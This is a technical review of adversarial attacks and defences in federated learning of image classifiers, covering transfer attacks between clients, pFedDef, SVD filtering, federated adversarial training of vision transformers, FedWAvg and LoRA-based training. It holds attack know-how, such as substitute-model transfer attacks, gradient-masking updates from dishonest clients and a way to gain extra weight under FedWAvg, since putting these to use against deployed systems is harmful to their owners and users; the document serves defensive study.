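Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's data, but measured accuracy under attack on images made from the attacker's data. When clients hold different kinds of images, the victim's personalised model may misclassify some of the attacker's images even when they are unaltered. Kim and colleagues don't report that error rate, so the drop in accuracy from 76% to 13% may overstate the effect of the attack on FedEM.

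### Attackers with an old copy or no copy

A client that leaves the federation can keep its last copy of the model. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, tested how often images that fool such a copy also fool the finished model. They split CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients and trained a ResNet-50 for about 75 epochs. This transfer rate, which counts only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, was 90.0% for a copy saved at epoch 20, 91.5% at epoch 40 and 94.7% at epoch 60. An attacker therefore doesn't need the current weights, at least when client data are similar.

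Their main experiments concern attackers who never get the model, for instance because an app encrypts it. These attackers can still pool the data they hold as clients and train a substitute model on it. With ordinary training, the transfer rate was 2.5% with one client's data, 57.7% with ten clients' and 83.9% with thirty clients'. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet and adding data augmentation raised the rate for one client's data to 36%.

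A substitute trained centrally on all 100 clients' data had a transfer rate of 68.9%, lower than that of one trained on thirty clients' data. Li and colleagues suggest that a centrally trained model differs from a federated one even when both are trained on the same data. When the attackers instead trained their substitute by federated learning among themselves, the transfer rate kept rising with the number of clients and reached 99%.

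Li and colleagues also found that attacks from a centrally trained substitute model transferred less well when each client held fewer classes. This may help against outsiders, but it does not apply to a client that holds the federated model itself.

### Two measures of how similar two models are

Kim and colleagues used two measures to explain why some attacks transfer. The first, inter-boundary distance, comes from Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Start at a picture $x$ and move in a fixed direction $d$ until model $h$ changes its prediction. The distance covered is

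$$N_d(h, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : h(x + \epsilon d) \neq h(x)\}$$

and the inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models' values:

$$I_d(h, h', x) = |N_d(h, x) - N_d(h', x)|$$

The distance between two models' decision boundaries can be measured in the direction of an adversarial image built on the first model, or of the nearest real image from another class. If the distance in the adversarial direction is small, an attacker only has to go slightly beyond their own model's boundary to cross the victim's as well.

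The second measure, gradient alignment, comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. If the attacker takes a step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ along their own input gradient $g_A$, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_V \approx \epsilon\, \|g_V\|_2 \cos(g_A, g_V)$$

where $g_V$ is the victim's input gradient. With identical models, the cosine is 1 and the attack has its full white-box effect. If the gradients are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the step does nothing to the victim, to a first approximation.

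The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how the measures are related. The attacker's model has the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, and the picture $(0.6, 0.6)$ scores 0.1, which means "dog". Suppose the victim's model has the score $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.7$, which is also 0.1 for this picture. The cosine between the gradients is 0.8. The picture crosses the attacker's boundary after moving 0.045 along the attacker's gradient and the victim's after 0.056, so the inter-boundary distance is 0.011. A step of 0.05 fools only the attacker's model, but a step of 0.06 fools both. A victim with the score $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.7$ also gives the picture 0.1, but its gradient is at right angles to the attacker's, so no step in this direction can fool it.

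Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. On average, an image had to move a distance of 1.64 to cross the first model's decision boundary, and the second model's boundary was 0.32 away from the first. The attack could move the image by up to 5, far more than it needed to. They also built a dataset on which attacks did not transfer between two simple kinds of model, so transfer is common but not inevitable.

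For CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues report an average adversarial inter-boundary distance of 0 for FedAvg, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training. Their alignment figures, in the same order, are 0, 0.78 and 1.31. They don't give a formula for the alignment figures, but lower values mean closer alignment, so the figures can't be plain cosines. Both measures rank the three methods in the same order as the attack results.

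### The pFedDef defence

Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, combines FedEM with adversarial training. At regular intervals, each client uses PGD on its current personalised model to turn part of its training data (half in the main experiments) into adversarial images. The clients then continue FedEM training on the mixed data. Clients with spare computing power generate extra adversarial images to make up for clients with too little.

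On CIFAR-10, pFedDef had a robust accuracy of 48% against attacks from other participants, compared with 30% for FedAvg with adversarial training. The 60% gain in the paper's abstract is this relative increase, which equals 18 percentage points. pFedDef had lower clean accuracy (66% vs. 80%) and lower robust accuracy against attacks from outsiders (62% vs. 77%).

If all mistakes are equally bad, pFedDef is the better choice on CIFAR-10 only when attacks by participants make up more than about 44% of all images. The case for it is much stronger on CelebA, where robust accuracy rose from 18% to 35% and clean accuracy stayed at 78%.

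Clients that used ordinary federated adversarial training and then continued training on their own data became about as robust as clients using pFedDef, a more complex method. Their clean accuracy eventually fell, however, as the models overfitted. FedEM's mixture of components may therefore matter less than the differences between the clients' models.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training pushes the clients' models further apart, because the adversarial inter-boundary distance rose from 4.48 under FedEM to 32.7 under pFedDef. But adversarial training also moves each model's boundary away from the data, which can increase this measure by itself. For example, if two boundaries at distances 1 and 2 from the data both move ten times as far away, the difference grows from 1 to 10, though the relative difference stays the same. The alignment figure, which doesn't have this problem,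 hardly changed (0.78 to 0.85).

They also tested attackers who work together. Up to three clients, each with data from a different underlying distribution, computed changes to the same picture and averaged them. This made attacks on FedEM more successful but had little effect on pFedDef. A single attacker already holds all three components, so a better test would be to have that attacker optimise one image against many possible mixture weights at once. Kim and colleagues report no such attack, so the 48% may be too high for an attacker who knows how pFedDef works.

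Attacks should transfer less well between models that differ more. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) let every node choose its own architecture, optimiser and training schedule. Robust accuracy against a strong transfer attack on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 41.2%. This result doesn't carry over to ordinary federated learning, because FedAvg can't average models with different architectures and because the nodes in this system classify each image together.

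### Are clients with different data safer?

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that links transfer to the clients' label distributions (the share of each class in their data). The paper studies FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w - w^t\|^2$ to each client's loss to keep its weights $w$ close to the shared weights $w^t$.

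They measure transfer by the gap between the attacker's loss and the victim's loss on the same adversarial image $x'$, where a smaller gap counts as better transfer. With one correction, explained below, their theorem is

$$|\mathcal{L}_A(x') - \mathcal{L}_V(x')| \;\le\; \iota\, \eta\, G_{max}\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}, \qquad D = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |p_V(c) - p_A(c)|$$

$p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and victim's data, so $D$ is 0 for identical shares and 2 for clients with no class in common. $G_{max}$ is the largest weight gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is the number of local training steps in a round. The factor $b$ equals $1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient changes with the weights.

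The proof has three steps:

1. The Lipschitz assumption states that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ for each unit of distance between two sets of weights. The loss gap is therefore at most $\iota\,\|w_A - w_V\|$, and the rest of the proof only has to deal with weights.
2. Both clients begin the round with the same shared weights, so their distance starts at zero.
3. Each local step multiplies the existing distance by at most $b$ and adds at most $\eta\, G_{max} D$, because the clients see the classes in different proportions. Adding up $m$ steps gives the bound.

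The corrected $D$ takes the absolute values of the differences $p_V(c) - p_A(c)$ before adding them up, which is also how Xiong and colleagues measure the difference between clients in their experiments. The published version omits the absolute values. Each client's shares add up to one, so the published sum is always zero, and the proof would imply that all clients have identical models. The published theorem also has a plus sign where the proof multiplies.

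Even when corrected, the bound is probably very loose. Nobody knows $\iota$ for a large network, and a single value has to cover every image and every pair of models. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\mu$, $b$ is above 1 and the bound grows exponentially with the number of local steps. At $b = 1.01$, for example, a difference from the first of 500 steps is multiplied by more than 140 by the last step. The proof also assumes that a given class looks the same at every client, which would not hold for, say, two hospitals with different scanners.

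A more basic problem is that an upper bound on the loss gap can't show that dissimilar clients are safe. When $D$ is small, the bound can force the two losses to be close, so an image that fools the attacker's model badly will probably fool the victim's. When $D$ is large, the bound allows a large gap but doesn't require one. Showing that dissimilar clients are safer would take a lower bound on the gap, and even that would not be enough. If an image has a loss of 12 on the attacker's model and 5 on the victim's, the gap is 7, but the victim's model still gives the correct class a probability below 1%, so with ten classes it must misclassify the image. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by defining transfer as the victim's loss.

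Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on transfer that shrinks as client data become more uneven, and they take this as support for their finding that transfer declines. But a lower bound only sets a minimum, so it can shrink even if actual transfer doesn't.

Differences between clients helped little in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. They trained two CNNs, VGG11 and WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 10 or 100 clients. The loss gap grew with $D$, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, and attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the models' weights increased. Yet all four attacks, with a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps, reduced the accuracy of undefended models to below 1%, even with non-IID data. FedProx clients return to the shared weights every round, so their models may never differ enough to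 protect them.

### Filtering the image by matrix decomposition

Xiong and colleagues also propose a defence that filters each picture before it enters the network. It treats the picture as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, $x = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits the picture into a sum of simple patterns. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, give the strength of each pattern. The defence multiplies them by a learned mask $M$ and reassembles the picture:

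$$x_{filtered} = U(\Sigma \odot M)V^\top$$

Training is meant to weaken the patterns that attacks exploit. The clients learn the mask together with the network, weighting the losses on clean and adversarial images equally.

The table gives results for non-IID clients under VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack designed to transfer well.

| Dataset and model | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked | With the filter: clean | With the filter: attacked |
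|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 86.14% | 47.52% | 83.56% | 52.58% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 74.50% | 47.47% | 77.49% | 56.73% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 93.56% | 27.64% | 94.05% | 28.95% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 90.75% | 23.47% | 92.00% | 25.20% |

Adversarial training provides most of the protection, since undefended models stay below 1%. The filter adds five to nine points on CIFAR-10 and less than two on SVHN. With IID clients, adversarial training alone gave VGG11 81.57% on CIFAR-10, so the more dissimilar clients were less robust here.

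The filter would probably be weak against an attacker who prepares for it. $\Sigma$ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, so only the mask's diagonal has any effect, and for a CIFAR-10 image that is 32 numbers per colour channel. A participant trains their own mask and could compute gradients through the whole filter. Xiong and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the filter.

### What is known about vision transformers

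No published study appears to have measured how well adversarial images transfer between clients' ViTs. Kim et al., Li et al. and Xiong et al. all tested CNNs on images, and every architecture that Andreina et al. list is convolutional. The literature is small even for CNNs. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a recent survey, cites only one study in its entry on internal evasion attacks, with the same three main datasets that Kim et al. used.

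The result for FedAvg doesn't depend on the architecture, because two copies of a model with the same weights always give the same predictions. PGD's near-total success against undefended ViTs, described in the previous section, therefore also applies when a client attacks its peers.

The closest evidence for personalised ViTs is in *Lorica* (2025), which tests fine-tuned ViTs against an attack built on the public pretrained model they started from. Federated ViTs usually start from such a model, and clients may change only a small part of it, so their models could well stay more alike than those of Kim and colleagues' FedEM clients. Attacks would then transfer more easily between personalised ViTs than the CNN results suggest, but this is an untested guess.

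## What does federated adversarial training do for a vision transformer?

Federated adversarial training gives a ViT moderate robustness when clients hold similar data, but very little when each client holds only two classes. In the one detailed study of ViTs, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a small ViT on CIFAR-10 this way. Its robust accuracy was 35.6% with similar client data and 10.8% with two classes per client. Giving every image the same label would score 10%. Under plain FedAvg, these figures also apply to attacks by other participants, because all participants hold the same weights.

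### The objective and one round of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the clients' images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the most harmful change to each image that the limit allows:

$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_k}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

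Here $D_k$ is client $k$'s data and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so each client approximates it with PGD. One round in the study by Aldahdooh and colleagues works like this:

1. The server sends the shared weights to all five clients.
2. Each client divides its images into batches of 24 and picks half of each batch at random. It attacks those 12 images with seven steps of PGD, using the gradients of its own current model. Each step changes a colour value by 2/255, up to a limit of 8/255.
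3. The client takes one training step on the mixed batch of 12 altered and 12 unaltered images. It then attacks the next batch using the updated weights.
4. After one pass over its data, the client uploads its weights and the server averages them.

The altered images stay on the client, although the uploaded weights may reveal something about them. Half of each batch is unaltered, so the clients minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss, which favours clean accuracy.

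*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) introduced federated adversarial training. With 51 clients holding similar CIFAR-10 data, robust accuracy was 35.59%, compared with 38.58% for centralized training. Clean accuracy was 70.29%, compared with 75.20%.

Their more realistic test used handwritten characters from 3,500 users. Training failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial. It converged when the clients began with 10% adversarial images and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. Robust accuracy was then 33.69%, compared with 37.21% for central training. Finding such a schedule takes trial and error, which is difficult in a real federation because nobody has access to all the data.

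### Why the clients drift apart

Client drift is the tendency of clients' weights to move apart during local training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, trace part of it to the clients' different shares of each class. Even if cats look the same at every client, Bayes' rule gives each client a different correct answer for the same picture:

$$p_k(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p_k(y)}{\sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\, p_k(c)}$$

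Suppose a blurry picture fits "cat" and "dog" equally well. The model for a client whose data are 90% cats and 10% dogs should assign 90% probability to "cat", while the model for a client with the reverse proportions should assign 10%. Both predictions are right for their own client's data, but they require different weights, and averaging those weights may produce a model that suits neither client.

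A client that holds only images of cats and dogs soon has a model that almost never predicts "ship". This happens in ordinary training too, but adversarial training adds a feedback loop. PGD on that model changes cat images so that the model classifies them as dogs, so the model is rarely trained to resist changes that would make it classify a cat as a ship. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* that the adversarial images inherit the local model's bias and that training on them reinforces it.

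The evidence comes from CNNs. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, drift increased as the attack limit in training rose from 1/255 to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell 6.33 points from its best round to the last with a training limit of 2/255, and 13.06 points with 8/255. Overfitting may explain some of that fall, since adversarially trained models also lose robustness late in centralized training.

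However, drift predicts robustness poorly. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FedProx, which penalises distance from the shared weights, cut the final drift from 23.49 to 12.61 but raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack only from 29.17% to 30.11%. Their own method, SFAT, hardly reduced drift (to 21.86) but raised robust accuracy to 31.66%. SFAT gives more weight (1.4 times the normal amount in this test) to the client with the lowest loss on its adversarial images. When they gave that client only 0.6 times the normal weight, robust accuracy against 20-step PGD dropped from 32.58% to 24.36%.

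Chen and colleagues correct for client $k$'s class shares, $p_k(y)$, by adding $\log p_k(y)$ to the model's score for class $y$ during training. The model's unadjusted scores then only have to capture $p(x \mid y)$, which is the same for every client if each class looks the same everywhere. On a very uneven split of CIFAR-10, the correction mostly restored clean accuracy, raising a CNN's from 46.96% to 64.69%. Robust accuracy rose from 26.74% to 31.12% against 20-step PGD, but only from 22.47% to 22.91% against AutoAttack.

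Another remedy is to give all clients a small common set of images. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that this significantly improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each client had one or two classes. But unless a suitable public collection exists, some clients must share images that federated learning was supposed to keep private.

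### Twelve vision transformers on CIFAR-10

Aldahdooh and colleagues posted their study in 2022 and revised it in 2026. The earlier work they found on federated adversarial training used only CNNs. They took models pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

The 12 variants combine four backbones with three classification heads. ViT-S and ViT-B are standard ViTs with about 22 million and 86.5 million parameters, respectively. T2T-ViT-14, the token-to-token model, merges neighbouring patches in several stages before the main blocks. TNT-S runs a small transformer inside each patch as well as the usual one across patches. The heads classify using the class token, the patch vectors or both.

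The table shows clean and robust accuracy for the class-token head under FedAvg.

| Backbone | IID: clean | IID: robust | Four classes: clean | Four classes: robust | Two classes: clean | Two classes: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.7% | 35.6% | 75.2% | 29.6% | 58.5% | 10.8% |
| ViT-B | 96.9% | 28.0% | 95.6% | 14.4% | 87.8% | 5.0% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 97.8% | 11.1% | 96.4% | 16.9% | 85.6% | 1.9% |
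| TNT-S | 83.5% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 31.9% | 57.7% | 11.9% |

Robust accuracy is measured on the whole test set, under the same seven-step attack that the clients used in training. Each pair of figures comes from the round with the highest robust accuracy, so the results are slightly optimistic. With ordinary federated training, ViT-S had a clean accuracy of 97.4% on IID data and 83.5% with two classes per client. Adversarial training therefore lowered its clean accuracy by about 15 and 25 points, respectively.

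ViT-B and T2T-ViT-14 lost far less clean accuracy on IID data but were also less robust. Aldahdooh and colleagues say that T2T-ViT-14's token-to-token step captures both local and global detail, which helps with unaltered images. They cite an earlier finding to explain the model's weakness under attack: PGD perturbations against it don't spread across all spatial frequencies. This finding describes the attack more than it explains why training failed to stop it.

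A simpler explanation is that adversarial training changed these two models too little. On IID data, ViT-B's clean accuracy stayed within two points of its accuracy after ordinary training. The architecture doesn't require this. When Mo and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B centrally on CIFAR-10, it reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, slightly higher than the smaller DeiT-S's 84.1% and 47.3%.

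Mo and colleagues also found that ViT-B and DeiT-S fell to 10% accuracy without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient step. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not mention gradient clipping and used the same learning rate for all 12 variants. Tuning the settings for each backbone might well give a different trade-off.

The attacks differed, so the gap between 47.3% and 35.6% doesn't measure how much federation lowers robustness. Mo and colleagues kept the images at 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker could change 3,072 colour values. Aldahdooh and colleagues enlarged the images first, which apparently let the attacker change 150,528 values, each by up to 8/255. The second attacker can make almost any change that the first can, and many more.

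Small differences in the table may be noise. T2T-ViT-14 was more robust with four classes per client than with IID data, and there is no obvious reason why uneven data should help. Aldahdooh and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary.

They also advise against heads that use only the patch vectors, but their results only partly support this. On IID data, the patch-only head was the least robust of the three heads on three of the four backbones. With two classes per client under FedAvg, it was more robust than the class-token head on all four backbones.

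### Weighting clients by their last layer

Aldahdooh and colleagues propose FedWAvg, an averaging rule that gives more weight to clients whose last layer still resembles the shared model's. They chose the last layer because differences in class proportions between clients affect it most. In their measurements, the clients' first layers became more alike during training, but their ninth layers continued to differ.

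Let $g$ be the last layer of the shared model at the start of the round, written as one long vector, and let $l_k$ be client $k$'s last layer after training. The server computes the cosine $c_k$ between them and turns the cosines into weights $a_k$ that add up to one:

$$c_k = \frac{g \cdot l_k}{\|g\|\,\|l_k\|}, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{q c_k}}{\sum_j e^{q c_j}}$$

The factor $q$ controls how strongly the rule favours similar clients. At $q = 0$ all clients count equally, which is the same as FedAvg when clients have equal amounts of data. A very large $q$ gives nearly all the weight to the most similar client.

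The same weights can be written in terms of drift. If $\hat g$ and $\hat l_k$ are the two vectors scaled to length one, the squared distance between them is

$$d_k = \|\hat g - \hat l_k\|^2 = 2 - 2c_k$$

Substituting $c_k = 1 - d_k/2$ gives $e^{q c_k} = e^q\, e^{-q d_k/2}$. The factor $e^q$ is the same for every client and cancels, so

$$a_k = \frac{e^{-q d_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-q d_j/2}}$$

The weight falls exponentially as the drift $d_k$ grows. The drift theorem concerns the weighted average $\bar d = \sum_k a_k d_k$. Differentiating the weights gives $\partial a_k / \partial q = \tfrac{1}{2} a_k (\bar d - d_k)$, and therefore

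$$\frac{\partial \bar d}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k d_k (\bar d - d_k) = -\frac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_a(d) \le 0$$

where $\text{Var}_a(d)$ is the variance of the drifts under the weights $a_k$. Raising $q$ can therefore never increase the weighted average drift, and it lowers it whenever the clients' drifts differ.

If two clients have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, their drifts are 0.2 and 1.0. Equal weights give an average drift of 0.6. With $q = 1$, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, and the average is 0.52. With $q = 10$, they are 0.98 and 0.02, and the average is 0.21.

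The theorem is correct but proves little about robustness. It treats the drifts in a given round as fixed, so neither client in the example has drifted any less. The average falls only because the second client now has very little weight. This can be harmful when, for example, ten classes are split among five clients with two each, because the server may give little weight to the only client with images of ships. Aldahdooh and colleagues say they have not proved a link between lower drift and higher robust accuracy, and they don't prove that training with FedWAvg converges.

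In these experiments, FedWAvg helped mainly on the most uneven data. With two classes per client and $q = 10$, it was more robust than FedAvg for 10 of the 12 variants, and its robust accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average across all 12. For ViT-B with the class-token head, robust accuracy rose from 5.0% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.8% to 83.6%. The gains were largest for ViT-B and T2T-ViT-14, the two least robust backbones, while TNT-S gained nothing on average. With four classes per client, FedWAvg at $q = 10$ was more robust than FedAvg for only 3 of the 12 variants.

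The weights became almost equal after about ten rounds, so any benefit must come from the early part of training. Even the improved ViT-B scores less than four percentage points above the 10% it would get by always giving the same answer.

### Does correcting for drift make matters worse?

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested FedProx and two other established methods for limiting drift, SCAFFOLD and FedGate. They concluded that all three make ViTs less robust than plain FedAvg does. SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local training step:

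$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g_k - v_k + v)$$

In this formula, $g_k$ is the client's current weight gradient, $v_k$ estimates the direction in which this client usually moves, and $v$ estimates the direction for all clients together. If a client tends to move away from the others, the correction cancels that tendency. FedGate is designed to do the same but is simpler, because it needs no separate correction terms from the server.

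The detailed results support the conclusion only for uneven data. The table shows the number of variants, out of 12, for which each method was more robust than FedAvg.

| Data | FedProx | FedGate | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Four classes per client | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two classes per client | 1 | 3 | 3 |

On IID data, FedGate and SCAFFOLD usually beat FedAvg, though mostly by less than a point. With four classes per client, FedAvg does better almost without exception, and the differences are large. ViT-S with the class-token head scored 29.6% under FedAvg, about 21% under FedGate and 20% under SCAFFOLD. With two classes per client, FedAvg again does better, with seven exceptions in 36 comparisons, but most of the scores are too low to make the ranking very informative.

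Aldahdooh and colleagues' explanation is that ViTs drift less than CNNs, which leaves these methods little to correct. That would explain results equal to FedAvg's, but not worse ones. In ordinary federated training, all the methods had similar clean accuracy on IID data and with four classes per client. *FedACT* reports similar results for ViT-Tiny on mildly uneven CIFAR-10 data, where FedProx and SCAFFOLD came within one point of FedAvg. With two classes per client, however, the three methods nearly always had lower clean accuracy than FedAvg even without adversarial training, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of their poor results there.

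FedProx may have performed poorly because of its settings. It trailed FedAvg by almost seven points for ViT-S even on IID data, where there is little drift to correct. Aldahdooh and colleagues used a penalty strength of $\mu = 0.1$, which Qu and colleagues had tuned for ordinary training. A strong penalty slows learning, and FedProx did converge slowly in the 50 rounds. Zhu and colleagues used 0.01, and when they raised it to 0.1 on SVHN, their CNN's robust accuracy fell from 68.44% to 67.15%.

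Training with SCAFFOLD and FedGate was unstable on uneven data, possibly because their corrections go out of date. The corrections rely on earlier gradients, but in adversarial training the images change along with the model. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

Results for CNNs are also mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that FedProx (30.11%) and SCAFFOLD (31.03%) were both more robust than FedAvg (29.17%) under AutoAttack on uneven CIFAR-10 data. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking depended on the attack. With standard adversarial training, switching from FedAvg to FedProx raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 26.74% to 28.48%, but lowered it against AutoAttack from 22.47% to 21.31%. SCAFFOLD also did better than FedAvg against PGD and worse against AutoAttack. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only seven-step PGD, so a stronger attack might change their ranking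 too.

### Dishonest clients during training

Federated adversarial training relies on clients to generate adversarial images and train on them honestly. Zizzo and colleagues studied what happens when some clients don't. They trained with 51 clients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used averaging rules designed to resist malicious updates.

One of these rules, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attackers, 24 of the 51 clients, submitted models with one retrained layer that masked the gradients. The shared model then seemed to have a robust accuracy of 81.99% against standard PGD, so a server that ran only this test would have accepted it as robust. When Zizzo and colleagues rescaled the model's scores before computing gradients, robust accuracy fell to 0.29%.

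Two other rules held up better against a different attack, which aimed to disrupt training. Trimmed Mean, which discards extreme values for each weight, fell from 92.82% to 46.20% with 24 attackers. Bulyan, which combines both ideas, fell from 92.71% to 79.01%, but it faced only 12 attackers, the most it is designed to withstand.

FedWAvg offers no such protection, as Aldahdooh and colleagues acknowledge. It may even help an attacker, because a client that returns the last layer unchanged gets the highest possible cosine, 1, whatever it has done to the other layers. If the honest clients' cosines are all 0.9 and $q = 10$, the dishonest client gets $e^{10 \cdot 0.1} \approx 2.7$ times the weight of each honest one.

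### Cost and limits

The main drawback is the extra computation on the clients. For a batch of 24 images, ordinary training processes each image once. Adversarial training also processes 12 of them seven more times, for a total of 108 image passes, or 4.5 times as many. One 50-round run took Aldahdooh and colleagues about six hours on a single professional graphics card.

Adversarial training doesn't change the size of the upload. With four bytes per parameter, each client uploads between 82 MiB (T2T-ViT-14) and 330 MiB (ViT-B) per round. With five clients and 50 rounds, total traffic in both directions is about 41 GiB for ViT-S and 161 GiB for ViT-B. ViT-B also needs about 990 MiB of memory on each client, not counting activations. This workload suits hospitals or companies better than phones. Clients could reduce the traffic by training and sending only a small part of the model.

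FedWAvg adds almost no further overhead, since the server already receives each client's last layer. SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic. Aldahdooh and colleagues say in their discussion that FedGate also doubles it, but their own overhead comparison lists the same traffic for FedGate as for FedAvg.

All the ViT results come from one dataset and five clients that took part in every round. Aldahdooh and colleagues expect FedWAvg's advantage to persist or grow with more clients, but they haven't tested this.

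They also didn't train a CNN under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether the ViT's large advantage on uneven data carries over to adversarial training. A rough comparison gives little sign that it does. Zhu and colleagues trained a small CNN with five clients, each of which had 92% of the images from two CIFAR-10 classes and 2% of the images from every other class. Its clean accuracy was 58.1%, almost the same as that of ViT-S with two classes per client, but its robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 32.6%, three times that of ViT-S. The few images from other classes and the smaller image size may each account for much of that difference.

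The evaluation attack is probably also too weak, because it is the same seven-step PGD that the models trained against. For CNNs trained with FedAvg on uneven CIFAR-10 data, switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and by 4.3 in Chen and colleagues'. On the handwritten characters, Zizzo and colleagues saw drops of 10 to 20 points when they used 100 steps and 40 random restarts. A four-point drop would leave ViT-S with about 32% robust accuracy on IID data and 7% with two classes per client.

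## Can clients train for robustness by changing only a small part of the model?

In one centralised test on CIFAR-10, training about 1% of a ViT-Base's parameters on adversarial images made the model slightly more robust than training all of them. In a federation, this would cut each client's upload from 330 MiB per round to about 4 MiB. Tianyu Qi, Lei Xue and colleagues ran the test and built two federated defences on this idea, *Sylva* (ACM CCS 2025) and its extension *Lorica* (revised February 2026). In both, each client also keeps its classifier, the last part of the model, private. Nobody has measured how much this protects one client from another.

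### Low-rank adaptation

A linear layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$Y = X(W_0 + AB)$$

$A$ is an $n_{in} \times r$ matrix and $B$ is an $r \times n_{out}$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is small. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $A$ usually starts with small random values and $B$ with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. When training ends, the client can add $AB$ to $W_0$, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

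In ViT-Base, the matrix that produces the queries has $768 \cdot 768 = 589{,}824$ weights. At rank 4, LoRA's $A$ and $B$ together have $4 \cdot (768 + 768) = 6{,}144$ weights. A variant called LoRA-FA also freezes $A$ at its random starting values and trains only the 3,072 weights in $B$, about 0.5% of the number in the query matrix.

Freezing $A$ also saves memory. If $G$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $Y$, the two gradients are

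$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L} = X^\top G B^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_B \mathcal{L} = (XA)^\top G$$

A client that trains $A$ must keep all of $X$ in memory until it computes the gradient. For one image in ViT-Base, that is $197 \cdot 768 = 151{,}296$ numbers per layer. A client that trains only $B$ can store $XA$ instead, which has 788 numbers. *LoRA-FA* (2023) presents this saving as its main memory advantage, and *CARE-LoRA* (2026) points out that several other popular LoRA variants still store the whole input.

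LoRA-FA also suits federated averaging. If all clients share the same frozen $A$, averaging their $B$ matrices gives exactly the average of their updates. This is not generally true when clients train both matrices. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, 1 and 2 at one client and 3 and 4 at another. The average of the two products is $(2 + 12)/2 = 7$, but multiplying the averages of $A$ and $B$ gives $2 \cdot 3 = 6$.

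The saving in computation is smaller. Each PGD step needs a gradient at the pixels, so the client has to run the whole network forwards and backwards even if most of its weights are frozen.

Qi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 without federation. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for an image and for its altered version.

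| Model | Training | Trained parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Memory | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | Full | 7.37M | 60.14% | 53.28% | 1.04 GB | 1,130 |
| ViT-T | LoRA | 1.95M | 63.27% | 58.72% | 0.89 GB | 840 |
| ViT-T | LoRA-FA | 0.98M | 63.38% | 57.28% | 0.45 GB | 750 |
| ViT-B | Full | 84.84M | 64.37% | 59.02% | 4.86 GB | 1,900 |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 2.06M | 69.73% | 61.14% | 3.14 GB | 1,600 |
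| ViT-B | LoRA-FA | 1.04M | 69.43% | 62.10% | 1.57 GB | 1,460 |
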